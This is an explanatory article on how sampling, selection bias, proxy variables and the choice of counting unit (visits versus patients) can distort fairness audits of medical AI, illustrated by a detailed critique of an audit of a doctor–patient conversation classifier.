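# How sampling and the choice of variables bias fairness audits of medical AI

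## What a fairness audit assumes about its data

A fairness audit of medical AI tests whether a system works worse for some groups of patients than for others. The system might predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, read mammograms, or draft visit notes. Auditors run it on data from patients whose true condition they know, score its output for each group, and compare the scores. They may group patients by race, sex, age, insurance, income, or housing.

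Researchers often call comparing a model's performance across groups a disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) avoid the word "audit" in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed parties and duties. Such an examination usually covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. Writers on medical AI mostly use "audit" to mean the comparison itself.

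Audits score groups separately because an overall score can hide a failure in one group. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a system is right about all 90 people from one group in a dataset and wrong about all 10 from another, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Hospitals in the United States now commonly look for such differences. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a survey that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 74% said they had evaluated it for bias, and 57% said they had done so for all or most of their models.

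### Four scores from one table

Many medical audits examine systems that give a yes-or-no output. The system either flags a patient as ill or doesn't, and the patient either is ill or isn't, so there are four possible results. The invented counts below are for a system that screens 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 140 |
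| Ill but not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 80 |
| Healthy and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 720 |

The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of ill patients whom the system flags: TP / (TP + FN). It is 80/100 = 0.80 in group 1 and 140/200 = 0.70 in group 2.
- The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the system flags by mistake: FP / (FP + TN). It is 0.10 in both groups.
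- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really are ill: TP / (TP + FP). It is 80/170 = 0.47 in group 1 and 140/220 = 0.64 in group 2.
- The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who are in fact ill: FN / (FN + TN). It is 20/830 = 0.024 in group 1 and 60/780 = 0.077 in group 2.

So the system misses more of the ill patients in group 2, raises false alarms equally often in both groups, and is more often right when it flags someone in group 2. Whether it looks unfair depends partly on which score the auditors report. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) match the scores to named fairness criteria. "Equalized odds" requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups, and "predictive parity" requires equal positive predictive value.

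A system can rarely meet all of these criteria at once, because positive predictive value and the false omission rate depend on prevalence, the share of people who are ill (10% in group 1 and 20% in group 2). Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) show this in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, using a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. Recurrence was more common among non-White patients (13.1%) than among White patients (9.5%). Even if the model had the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, its positive predictive value would be 0.167 for non-White patients and 0.122 for White patients, and its false omission rate would be 0.035 for non-White patients and 0.025 for White patients.

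Watson and colleagues want auditors to choose the metric in advance, based on the harm each kind of error does. Sensitivity matters most where a missed case is the worse outcome. The false positive rate and positive predictive value matter more where needless follow-up is the main burden. The false omission rate suits a system whose flag brings extra help, since it measures the share of unflagged patients who needed that help.

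### From the records to the population

Each of these scores describes the patients in the table. Readers of an audit usually want to know about the target population, the larger group of everyone the conclusion is meant to cover. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) call this the reference population in *The Fragility of Fairness* and say auditors should state and defend their choice of it. They argue that it should at least be the population on which the system will run, and that there is sometimes a case for a broader one.

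The dataset distribution is the mix of groups, illnesses and situations in the auditors' data. In medicine, these data are usually a convenience sample, meaning records that were at hand rather than drawn by a method that gives each member of the population a known chance of inclusion. One example is a set of recorded doctor–patient conversations, which leaves out anyone who did not see a doctor.

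Let X be the patient's data, Y the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), A the patient's group, and S inclusion in the audit data (1 for those included, 0 for everyone else in the target population). P(X, Y, A) describes how often each combination of data, outcome and group occurs in the target population, and P(X, Y, A | S=1) describes how often each occurs among the people included in the audit. Auditors compute a score on the audit data and report it as if it held for the target population.

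For sensitivity, write Ŷ for the system's output, with 1 for a flag. What the auditors measure in group a is

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a, S=1)

and what they report is

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a).

The two are equal only if the system flags the same share of the group's ill members inside the data as in the whole population. This is the representativeness assumption, applied to one score. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, put it generally: an estimate of a fairness metric is unbiased only if the labelled data accurately reflect the population on which the model will run. (Labelled data are records that carry the true outcome.)

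An auditor cannot tell from the records alone whether the assumption holds, because everyone in them was selected (S=1). Pfohl and colleagues likewise point out that a model that predicts well on the available data may be systematically wrong about the target population, and that nobody can detect this from the data without knowing how the selection worked.

The answer can also depend on whom the auditors mean to cover. Barocas and colleagues hold that data from a system's own context of use will reflect the population of interest if little changes over time. That is right when the population of interest is the people who encounter the system, but less reassuring when the question is whether a health service treats everyone in its area equally well, since some of those people never reach the system. Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where an employer with a history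 of discrimination can look fair when judged against its own applicants because the people it used to reject have stopped applying.

### Too few records, or the wrong ones

The term "poor representation" covers two different problems. A group may have few records, or its recorded members may differ from those who weren't recorded.

Sampling error, the chance error of any finite sample, is larger when there are fewer records. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With a sensitivity of 0.80 on 50 cases, that is 1.96 × √(0.16/50) = 0.11, so the interval runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.91. On 5,000 cases, the margin is only 0.011. The margin for a gap between two groups combines both groups' margins, so it depends mostly on the smaller group. If one group has 5,000 cases and the other has 50, the gap in sensitivity has a margin of about 11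 percentage points.

The n in this formula counts only ill patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN* that the precision of a sensitivity gap depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not on that group's total size. A large dataset can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of the gap. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual pair of human readers with one human reader and an AI system on the mammograms of 45,602 women in England. Only 723 of the women counted as positive cases, and 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases each. The subgroup screened on one manufacturer's machines had 35. In that subgroup, the sensitivity of the AI-assisted reading was 5.7 points lower than that of two human readers, with an interval from 14.3 points lower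 to no difference.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, gives a rough minimum of 139 patients with the disease in each subgroup to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points. If one in ten patients has the disease, each subgroup needs about 1,400 patients in total.

Auditors can also mistake a lack of evidence for fairness, because a test may find no statistically significant difference between groups when the sample is too small to detect one. Watson and colleagues propose that auditors set a tolerable difference beforehand and then test whether the true difference falls within it. In their example, the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities must fall between 0.80 and 1.25, and the auditors want an 80% chance of confirming equality where it exists. This takes about 1,200 patients when a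 quarter are ill and a quarter belong to the disadvantaged group, but about 30,700 when only 1% are ill. Even that margin is generous. A system that found 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in the other would have a ratio of 0.80, right at the limit, and Watson and colleagues think such a system would probably be unacceptable.

Collecting more records of the same kind reduces sampling error but not selection bias, the systematic error that arises when inclusion in the data depends on things related to what the auditors are measuring. Suppose that half of a group's ill members see a doctor regularly and half seldom do, and that a system detects 90% of cases among the regular attenders and 60% among the rest. Its true sensitivity for the group is 0.75. If regular attenders make up 80% of the ill people in the records, the measured sensitivity will centre on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 =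 0.84. With 50 cases, the margin of error is ten points, so an interval around 0.84 still includes the true value. With 5,000 cases, the interval narrows to between 0.83 and 0.85 and excludes it.

Counting the members of each group does not reveal this second problem. A group can make up the right share of a dataset, or half of the dataset, and still be represented only by its healthier, richer or more frequently treated members. Selection also affects some scores more than others, because it can change the prevalence in the data, the kind of cases, or both.

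De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues measured how large the error can get, using simulated data for which they knew the true answer. Each dataset had 25,000 records, of which either a tenth or half were labelled. Under the strongest selection they tried, the ordinary uncorrected estimates of the gap between groups were off by 25 to 40 percentage points on average. They built these datasets to be difficult, so the figures don't show how large the error is at a typical hospital. An error of that size could lead auditors to pass a system that treats groups very differently, or reject one that doesn't.

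Selection of this kind occurs in real medical records, often through the common and seemingly sound practice of keeping only patients whose records are complete enough to analyse. *Hidden in plain sight*, a study of electronic health records, found that sicker patients have more complete records, so a stricter completeness requirement leaves a sicker sample.

Roy and colleagues list three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: none exists, the auditors tested the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The output looks the same in each case. Selection bias is a fourth explanation, where the patients the system serves worst were never in the data.

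### Why auditors use the data at hand

Even if random sampling would remove the problem, few audits use it. The most obvious reason is cost. Barocas and colleagues compare four ways to get data (reusing an existing dataset, scraping one from public sources, taking records from the system's own setting, and recruiting people directly), and find reuse quicker and cheaper than building a new dataset. Privacy is another reason, because asking for consent requires contacting people, and existing datasets rarely provide a way to do so. An auditor also needs to know each patient's group and true outcome, and the outcome may take years to appear. Warren and colleagues relied on 39 months of follow-up to learn which women had cancer. A hospital that has treated the same patients for years already holds much of this information, while a new random sample would start with none. *Core concepts in statistics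 and research methods. Part 2* describes truly random sampling as usually impossible in clinical observational research. Convenience sampling can even look rigorous. *Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias*, which drew on the records of 3.6 million people, notes that it may maximize statistical power, but that only reduces sampling error.

Chang and colleagues found that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. They also found that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to check their models for bias locally, so patients of small rural hospitals are less likely to be included in a fairness audit.

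### The steps of an audit

No single procedure is standard. Barocas and colleagues set out the design choices in order, from the goal to the dataset, and *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a sequence that runs from scoping through testing to decisions after the audit. Together with the problems above, they suggest this order of work:

1. State the purpose of the audit and the target population.
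2. Settle who will conduct it, which system or component they will test, and whether they will test it before or after deployment.
3. Choose the unit of analysis (what counts as one item, such as a person or a visit), the outcome that will serve as the truth, the groups and the score.
4. Obtain the data, and trace who is missing from them.
5. Compute the score for each group and the gap between groups, with margins.
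6. Work out whether the gap comes from the system or from differences in the groups' case mix, meaning their illnesses, severities and types of visit.
7. Correct the result for selection where outside data about the population allow it, or give the range within which the true gap could lie.
8. Report the result with its assumptions, decide what to do about the system, and set a date for the next audit.

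When an audit uses a convenience sample, the data exist before the first step. This limits the third step, because auditors can compare only the groups that were recorded, and only on outcomes that someone had a reason to record.

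## A worked case: an audit of doctor–patient conversations

*Towards Fairness in Classifying Medical Conversations into SOAP Sections* (Ferracane and Konam, December 2020) checked whether a system that sorts the talk in a medical visit worked equally well for different groups of patients. Ferracane and Konam both worked for Abridge, the American company behind the system, and they describe their study as the first of its kind on doctor–patient conversations. They published the size of every group and the result of every comparison, so others can check their reasoning. The system belongs to an earlier generation than the large language models that now draft the whole clinical note, often inside an ambient scribe (software that listens to the visit). *Benchmark to Audit LLM Generated Clinical Notes for Disparities Arising from Biases* proposes a way to audit such notes.

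### The system and its data

The system assigned each utterance, roughly a sentence of speech, to a section of a SOAP note, a common format for clinical notes in the United States. The letters stand for the four sections:

- Subjective: what the patient reports, such as symptoms and past illnesses.
- Objective: what the doctor measures or observes.
- Assessment: the diagnosis.
- Plan: the next steps, such as a prescription or another appointment.

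A fifth class, None, covered small talk and anything else that didn't belong in the note. Abridge used the output to show patients the parts of the conversation they would need later, so the Plan mattered most. If the system missed Plan utterances, a patient could lose a reminder to fill a prescription or book a test.

*Towards an Automated SOAP Note* (Schloss and Konam, 2020) describes the underlying classifier. The classifier turns the words of an utterance into numbers that reflect their context, gives more weight to the informative words, and then takes into account the utterances before and after, because a remark like "let's do that again in March" makes little sense alone. Trained annotators created the correct answers for training and testing by writing a SOAP note from each transcript and marking the utterances that supported each entry. An utterance counted as Plan if it supported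 a Plan entry and as None if it supported no entry.

These labels are less reliable than a biopsy result. When two annotators worked on the same conversation, one person's labels predicted the other's with an F1 score of only 0.47. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with 1 as the best score.) The best model scored 0.48. Schloss and Konam point out that doctors and patients repeat themselves, so two annotators can write much the same note but cite different sentences. An audit that uses such labels will therefore count some outputs as errors even though another annotator would have agreed with the system.

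The full dataset held 63,000 human-transcribed conversations, which a third party had collected with the patients' consent. Abridge used 52,000 for training and kept 6,000 for final testing. Ferracane and Konam audited the remaining 5,000, which contained 1,148,589 utterances, or about 230 per conversation. Only 3.3% of the utterances belonged to the Plan and 2.1% to Objective, while 62.7% were labeled None. The system was weakest on the Plan, the section that mattered most, with an F1 score of 24.5 out of 100, compared with 51.3 for Subjective.

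### The groups, the metrics and the test

Ferracane and Konam chose their groups from research on unequal medical treatment, including a 2003 report by the Institute of Medicine. They compared 18 disadvantaged groups with matching advantaged groups:

- Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with White patients, and Black women and Hispanic women with White men.
- Female patients with male patients, and visits to female doctors with visits to male doctors.
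- Unemployed and retired patients with full-time workers.
- Nursing home residents and incarcerated patients with people living at home.
- Uninsured patients and those on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) with privately insured patients.
- Children under 18 and adults of 65 or over with other adults.
- Patients weighing at least 250 pounds with lighter patients, and psychiatrists' patients with other doctors' patients.
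- Visits in other states with visits in California, Florida and New York.

For each section of the note, they treated the output as yes or no, depending on whether the system put an utterance in that section. With 18 groups and five classes, they had 90 comparisons, and they scored each on three metrics. In the formulas, D is the disadvantaged group, A is the advantaged group, TPR is the true positive rate (sensitivity), FPR is the false positive rate and FOR is the false omission rate.

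- Average odds difference = [(FPR(D) − FPR(A)) + (TPR(D) − TPR(A))] / 2. Equality is 0, and a value below −0.1 favours the advantaged group.
- Equal opportunity ratio = TPR(D) / TPR(A). Equality is 1, and a value below 0.8 favours the advantaged group.
- False omission rate ratio = FOR(A) / FOR(D). Equality is again 1, and a value below 0.8 favours the advantaged group. The advantaged group is on top here because a high false omission rate is bad for patients.

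Values above 0.1 on the first metric, or above 1.25 on the other two, favour the disadvantaged group.

The average odds difference can be 0 even when a system performs worse for the disadvantaged group on both sensitivity and false positive rate. If sensitivity were ten points lower for that group and the false positive rate ten points higher, the two differences would cancel.

The thresholds also have less authority than they may seem to. Ferracane and Konam took them from Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney's *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) and describe them as based on guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under those guidelines, which cover employment decisions, the share of each group that receives a favourable outcome, such as a job, should be at least 80% of the better-off group's share. The guidelines don't cover sensitivity or false omission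 rates. Zhang and colleagues state that the average odds difference has no legal precedent and that policy makers must choose its acceptable range.

Ferracane and Konam used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gaps they found. In this test, the auditor measures the gap between two groups, then repeatedly shuffles the records between them at random and measures the gap again each time. If the real gap is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Ferracane and Konam used 1,000 shuffles for each comparison and required significance at the 1% level.

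A simple version of this test can give misleading results when the groups differ in something other than the metric. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated a classifier with the same false negative rate in two groups of 200 records, where 80% of the records were positive in one group and 20% in the other. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the simple version did so 12% of the time. Dividing each gap by its estimated standard error (studentizing) lowered the rate to 4.9%. Ferracane and Konam used the studentized version, which suits their data because groups of patients talk about different things.

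The paper doesn't state whether single utterances or whole conversations were shuffled. Utterances from one conversation share a patient, a doctor and a topic, so shuffling them separately would treat 230 related sentences as 230 independent pieces of evidence and make chance gaps look significant. The number of tests is also a concern. Three metrics on 90 comparisons make 270 tests, and at the 1% level two or three would be significant by chance even if the system treated every group equally.

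### Seven gaps out of 90

Seven comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in favor of the advantaged group. The last column gives the false omission rate ratio after Ferracane and Konam left out certain types of visits.

| Section | Groups | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity ratio | False omission rate ratio | Ratio without some visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Asian / White | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
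| Plan | Hispanic women / White men | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Plan | Incarcerated / living at home | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Objective | Uninsured / privately insured | −0.02 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Objective | 65 and over / 18 to 64 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| None | Black / White | −0.04 | 0.78 | 1.01 | not tried |
| None | Black women / White men | −0.04 | 0.76 | 1.01 | not tried |

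A ratio of 0.69 means that when the system left an utterance out of the Plan, the chance that it belonged there was about 1.45 times as high for Asian patients as for White patients. The absolute difference is small because only 3.3% of all utterances belonged to the Plan. A system that picked utterances at random would have a false omission rate of about 3.3%. If the rate for White patients were 2%, for example, the rate for Asian patients would be 2.9%, or nine more missed utterances in every thousand that the system left out.

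Each of the seven gaps crossed the threshold on only one metric. Ferracane and Konam found this reassuring, because algorithms tested on datasets with well-established unfairness tend to cross several thresholds. But the metrics measure different things. In the five Plan and Objective comparisons, the system found nearly the same share of the relevant utterances in both groups. The false omission rate also rises with prevalence, so much of the gap may come from Asian patients' visits containing more talk about next steps. In *Looking for Disparities in our Machine Learning Models*, a post on Abridge's website, Ferracane (2021) wrote that the company expected the amount of such talk to vary with the type of visit.

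The result for psychiatrists' patients shows the same problem more clearly. The system found a slightly smaller share of their Objective utterances than of other patients' (an equal opportunity ratio of 0.93), yet their false omission rate ratio for these utterances was 4.15, a large apparent advantage. That ratio is probably high because psychiatrists take few physical measurements, which leaves little for the system to miss.

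That was one of nine comparisons in which a disadvantaged group came out ahead by more than the threshold. Ferracane and Konam reported these in an appendix, not in their main results. Patients on Medicaid, for instance, had a ratio of 1.69 for the Plan. Nine gaps favoured disadvantaged groups and seven favoured advantaged ones, so the full results don't show a system that consistently favoured advantaged patients.

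For incarcerated patients' Objective utterances, the system crossed all three thresholds against the disadvantaged group, with an average odds difference of −0.17, an equal opportunity ratio of 0.63 and a false omission rate ratio of 0.75. Ferracane and Konam set this result aside because it rested on 75 utterances. That was statistically reasonable, but it left unresolved the one result with the pattern they associate with real unfairness.

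They also set aside the two gaps for Black patients, on the grounds that patients gain little when a system correctly recognises small talk. This is mostly fair, but small talk that the system misses is put in one of the other four classes. If it is put in the Plan, the patient has to find the real instructions among irrelevant lines.

### Leaving out some visits

Ferracane and Konam then looked for the cause of the gaps, starting with the phrases that usually mark a section. They gave high scores to phrases that were both common and closely tied to that section. "Blood" and "blood work" were strong signs of the Plan, but were less prominent in the conversations of Asian patients, Hispanic women and incarcerated patients. Words about future appointments, such as "next" and "months", were also less prominent in incarcerated patients' conversations. These differences suggested that the groups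 were seeing different kinds of doctor.

Ferracane and Konam found some differences in which specialists patients saw. Clinical cardiologists accounted for 5.3% of Asian patients' Plan utterances and 3.6% of White patients', and ophthalmologists for 1.0% and 0.2%. Visits to allergists were more common among Hispanic women (5.1%, against 2.3% for White patients). Visits to infectious disease specialists were more common among incarcerated patients (5.7%, against 1.9% for people living at home) and uninsured patients (6.3%, against 1.7% for the privately insured). When Ferracane and Konam excluded these visits, the three Plan ratios rose to 0.82 or 0.83. They concluded that the type of visit can sometimes account for the whole disparity.

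The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, mainly because the groups weren't compared on the same types of visits. The paper describes omitting visits from the disadvantaged group, such as cardiology and ophthalmology visits "from the Asian group", while the White group apparently kept its own. Removing difficult visits from only one group will make that group's results look better, whatever the cause of the gap.

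An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the system has a higher false omission rate for group D than for group A in both easy and difficult visits, and group D has more of the difficult visits.

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy visits: share of unflagged utterances | 95% | 90% |
| Easy visits: false omission rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Difficult visits: share of unflagged utterances | 5% | 10% |
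| Difficult visits: false omission rate | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| All visits: false omission rate | 2.4% | 3.36% |

The overall ratio is 2.4 / 3.36 = 0.71. If an auditor removes the difficult visits from group D alone, the ratio becomes 2.4 / 2.4 = 1.00 and the gap seems to vanish. Removing them from both groups gives 2.0 / 2.4 = 0.83, which correctly shows that the system does worse for group D even when the visits are of the same kind.

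In the real audit, the choice could have changed the verdict for Asian patients. Ferracane and Konam found that cardiology and ophthalmology visits were harder for the system whatever the patient's race. Removing those visits from the White group would therefore probably have lowered its false omission rate too. A 4% fall would have taken the ratio from 0.83 back below 0.80.

In the comparison for Hispanic women, allergist visits were harder for the system only within the Hispanic group. A type of visit that is hard for one group alone can't explain that group's disadvantage and is better seen as where the disadvantage occurs, so leaving such visits out removes evidence of it. Visits to infectious disease specialists weren't generally harder in the comparison between incarcerated patients and people living at home either, so the type of visit doesn't explain that gap well. Of the three Plan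 gaps, only the one for Asian patients fits an explanation based on visit type.

The strangest result is for uninsured patients. Ferracane and Konam write that leaving out infectious disease visits erased the disparity, but it changed the ratio from 0.67 to 1.71, which is a larger gap in the opposite direction. If the rate for privately insured patients stayed the same, more than half of the missed Objective utterances in the uninsured group must have come from those visits. The uninsured group had 12,518 utterances, or about 54 conversations of average length, so the 6.3% that were infectious disease visits amount to three or four conversations. The incarcerated group had about 35 conversations, so its 5.7% amounts to two. Results that depend on two to four conversations are very weak evidence about uninsured or incarcerated people in general.

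Finally, two groups can still differ when their ratio is inside the band from 0.8 to 1.25. At a ratio of 0.83, the false omission rate was still about 20% higher for Asian patients than for White patients. Ferracane and Konam also chose which visits to exclude after seeing the gaps, and removing a group's worst visits will narrow its gap.

### Who was in the 5,000 conversations

These results describe only the recorded conversations. To extend them to patients in general, Ferracane and Konam relied on "the (naïve) assumption that the dataset distribution reflects the true population distribution". They add that this assumption is probably false, and that bias had probably entered earlier, when they chose what to study. A set of recorded visits is likely to overrepresent people who see a doctor often, and it omits those who never go. They note that this disfavours groups who go less often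 for cultural or economic reasons, such as distrust of doctors or fear of losing a job over time off. They audited the classifier first because it was the part they could control.

Official figures show how much the sample differed from the population. For race and ethnicity, the best match is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Adult resident population of the United States, by race and ethnicity*, because its groups don't overlap and only 4% of the audited utterances came from children's visits. The insurance figures come from the Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* and cover all ages.

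| | Share of audited utterances | Share of US population, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77% | 62.9% |
| Black | 13% | 12.2% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 16.4% |
| Asian | 3% | 6.0% |
| Uninsured | 1% | 8.0% (all year) or 9.2% (when interviewed) |

Hispanic patients' share of the utterances was a little over a third of their share of the population, and Asian patients' share was about half. These comparisons are rough because the audit's percentages are based on utterances rather than people, so talkative patients count for more. Black patients' share was about the same as their share of the population, though that alone doesn't make those in the audit representative.

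Language may partly explain the low Hispanic and Asian shares. *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) used a related set of Abridge conversations, all in English. If the audited conversations were also all in English, patients who speak to their doctors in another language could not have been included. More than half of the visits in the related set were to cardiologists, a much larger share than in medical care overall. The audited set was broader in at least one respect, since 8% of its utterances came from visits to psychiatrists.

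### Crude proxies and missing details

The figure for uninsured patients should also be read with caution because many patient details were missing. Patients recorded as having private insurance, Medicaid or no insurance accounted for only 25% of the utterances. Some of the other patients probably had different insurance, such as Medicare, and some may not have had their insurance status recorded. Within the three recorded categories, uninsured patients accounted for about 4% of utterances, still only about half their national share. Employment status was available for 76% of the utterances, and weight for 92%. If clinics recorded these details more carefully for some patients than for others, the gaps between groups could reflect record-keeping as well as the system.

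Two of the groups were defined by proxies, which are recorded variables used in place of ones nobody measured. Ferracane and Konam had patients' weights but used no heights, so they counted anyone of at least 250 pounds as obese, and called this a crude proxy. Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more, which a person 5 feet 4 inches tall reaches at about 175 pounds. The 250-pound cut-off left many obese patients in the comparison group, particularly shorter people and women. This would tend to shrink any real gap between the groups, so finding no gap here is weak evidence of equal treatment.

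The audit used a visit to a psychiatrist as the proxy for mental illness. This puts a patient whose family doctor treats their depression in the comparison group. It also means that every conversation in the mental illness group is a psychiatric visit, so if the system does worse on those conversations, the auditors can't tell whether the patients' illness or the subject of the visit is responsible.

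Race and ethnicity shared a single field, which Ferracane and Konam acknowledge merges two ill-defined ideas. The four recorded groups add up to 99% of the utterances, so each patient seems to have had one label, and a Black Hispanic patient would have counted as either Black or Hispanic. The US census asks about race and ethnicity separately, but the Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) argues that a combined question would give a more accurate picture, especially of people with more than one identity. Whether people can give several answers and answer for themselves matters more than the number of questions. Here, the medical provider collected the information.

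### How far the findings extend

The audit's best-supported finding, which Ferracane and Konam barely discuss, is that in these 5,000 conversations the system found a similar share of Plan utterances for each disadvantaged group as for its comparison group. The equal opportunity ratio ranged from 0.91 for children to 1.05 for patients on Medicaid. For large groups such as women (0.98), Black patients (1.02) and retired patients (1.01), these ratios are reasonable evidence that the classifier itself worked about equally well on the recorded visits. There were too few conversations with incarcerated and uninsured patients to be confident either way.

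The finding is harder to extend to the people who used the product. Ferracane reported that Abridge had already delivered more than 90,000 "takeaways" to its users, but the audit included none of their data. The audit also tested the classifier on human-typed transcripts, whereas Schloss and Konam describe an approach that relies on automatic speech recognition. On a related set of medical conversations, Google's speech recogniser had a word error rate of around 40%. If such software makes more mistakes with some accents, patients with those accents will get worse summaries, and an audit of human-typed transcripts can't detect the difference.

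The audit can't show whether the system would work for people who rarely see a doctor. These patients might have more advanced illness, get more new diagnoses or know fewer medical terms, and any of these could make their conversations easier or harder to classify. Leaving out their visits could therefore have made the measured gaps too small or too large, and there is no way to tell which from the 5,000 conversations.

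## Choosing what to count, which outcome to use and how to define groups

Ferracane and Konam counted utterances, treated their annotators' marks as correct, and grouped patients by whatever details the clinics had recorded. Other auditors of the same conversations could have counted visits or patients, chosen another outcome, or grouped patients differently, and might have reported different gaps.

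### Visits, patients or people

The unit of analysis determines how much weight each person gets. If auditors count visits, a patient with eight visits a year has four times the weight of a patient with two, and someone who never sees a doctor has none.

A hypothetical system picks out the doctor's instructions from recorded visits, each of which contains one instruction. It finds 90% of the instructions for people who attend often and 70% for people who seldom do, perhaps because it can draw on notes from earlier visits. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each.

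| | Visits a year | Sensitivity | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent attenders | 8 | 0.90 | 500 | 200 |
| Infrequent attenders | 2 | 0.70 | 500 | 600 |
| Never attend | 0 | – | 0 | 200 |

The gap between the groups depends on the unit:

| Unit | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | (4,000 × 0.90 + 1,000 × 0.70) / 5,000 = 0.86 | (1,600 × 0.90 + 1,200 × 0.70) / 2,800 = 0.81 | 5 points |
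| People who attend | (500 × 0.90 + 500 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 0.80 | (200 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.70) / 800 = 0.75 | 5 points |
| Everyone, with 0 for those who never attend | 0.80 | (200 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 0.60 | 20 points |

A clinic should count visits if it wants to know how far it can rely on the system's output at the next visit. Counting attenders shows how well the system serves the average patient in each group, which is what a patient wants to know. A health service responsible for everyone in its area needs the last row, which shows how much of the benefit reaches each group.

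The 20-point figure depends on counting people who never attend as people for whom the system found nothing. This makes sense when the output is a benefit, such as a reminder to book a test, although a developer could fairly object that 15 of the 20 points come from non-attendance, which no change to the software would fix. It doesn't make sense for a system whose main risk is harm, such as one that prompts needless biopsies, because people who don't attend avoid that harm. Comparing the number of errors instead of error rates can reverse the result. The system misses 700 instructions a year in group A and 520 in group B, but only because group A has more visits.

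The gaps per visit and per attender match only by coincidence. If M is a patient's number of visits and s is the system's sensitivity for that patient, then

score per visit = score per attender + Cov(M, s) / mean(M),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the system works better for people who attend more. Here the extra term adds about six points to both groups' scores, so it cancels out of the gap. If group B's 200 frequent attenders came 20 times a year instead of eight, the group's score per visit would rise to 0.85 and the gap would shrink to less than one point. The gap per attender would still be five points, and the gap per person 20.

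Statisticians face the same choice in clinical trials that enrol a patient again at each new episode of illness. Kahan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings*, give the example of a trial in which half the patients have one episode and half have two. Counting patients gives the two halves equal weight, while counting episodes gives two-thirds of the weight to the patients with two episodes. Past trials of this kind have usually compared all treated episodes with all untreated ones, so they measured the effect across episodes rather than patients, whether or not the investigators intended this.

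The choice matters only if performance varies with attendance, and there is some evidence that it does. *PaReGTA* (2026), which presents a way to summarise patient records with a language model, includes results for patients with few and many visits. Of its 7,818 test patients, the 2,574 with at least eight recorded visit dates were more than three times as likely to have the outcome as the rest (36.8% against 11.5%). The model had a higher AUC but lower accuracy for these patients, so the direction of the difference depends on the measure. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median patient had three visit dates and one had 1,123, so an audit that counted visits would give that one patient the weight of about 374 typical patients.

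Visits are commonly concentrated among a few patients to a less extreme degree. Bas and Cakmak (2026), in *Impact of frequent emergency department visits on resource utilization*, studied 726,696 visits by 466,884 adults to one hospital in Istanbul and found that 5.8% of the patients made 20.4% of the visits. They stated the unit for every comparison, a practice worth copying. They also point out that when visits are converted to patients, counting a patient as positive if something happened at any visit gives frequent attenders more chances to qualify. Each of the 25 most common diagnoses affected a larger share of frequent attenders than of other patients, at least partly for this reason.

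The outcome often determines the best unit to count. *Development and validation of a novel metabolic-inflammatory health-related nomogram*, a study of older patients with diabetes and heart disease, counts hospital stays because its outcome is death during a stay. It also repeats the analysis using only each patient's first stay. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a study of cognitive decline, combines each participant's yearly predictions into one by majority vote because its statistical tests assume independent observations.

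The assumption that visits are independent fails when auditors count several visits by the same patient. If each patient contributes m visits and results from the same patient's visits have a correlation of ρ, then n visits carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 500 patients, eight visits each and a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 visits carry about as much information as 889 independent visits. Implausibly narrow margins of error are therefore one sign of a badly chosen unit. Another is a gap between groups that changes markedly when auditors recalculate it with each patient weighted equally.

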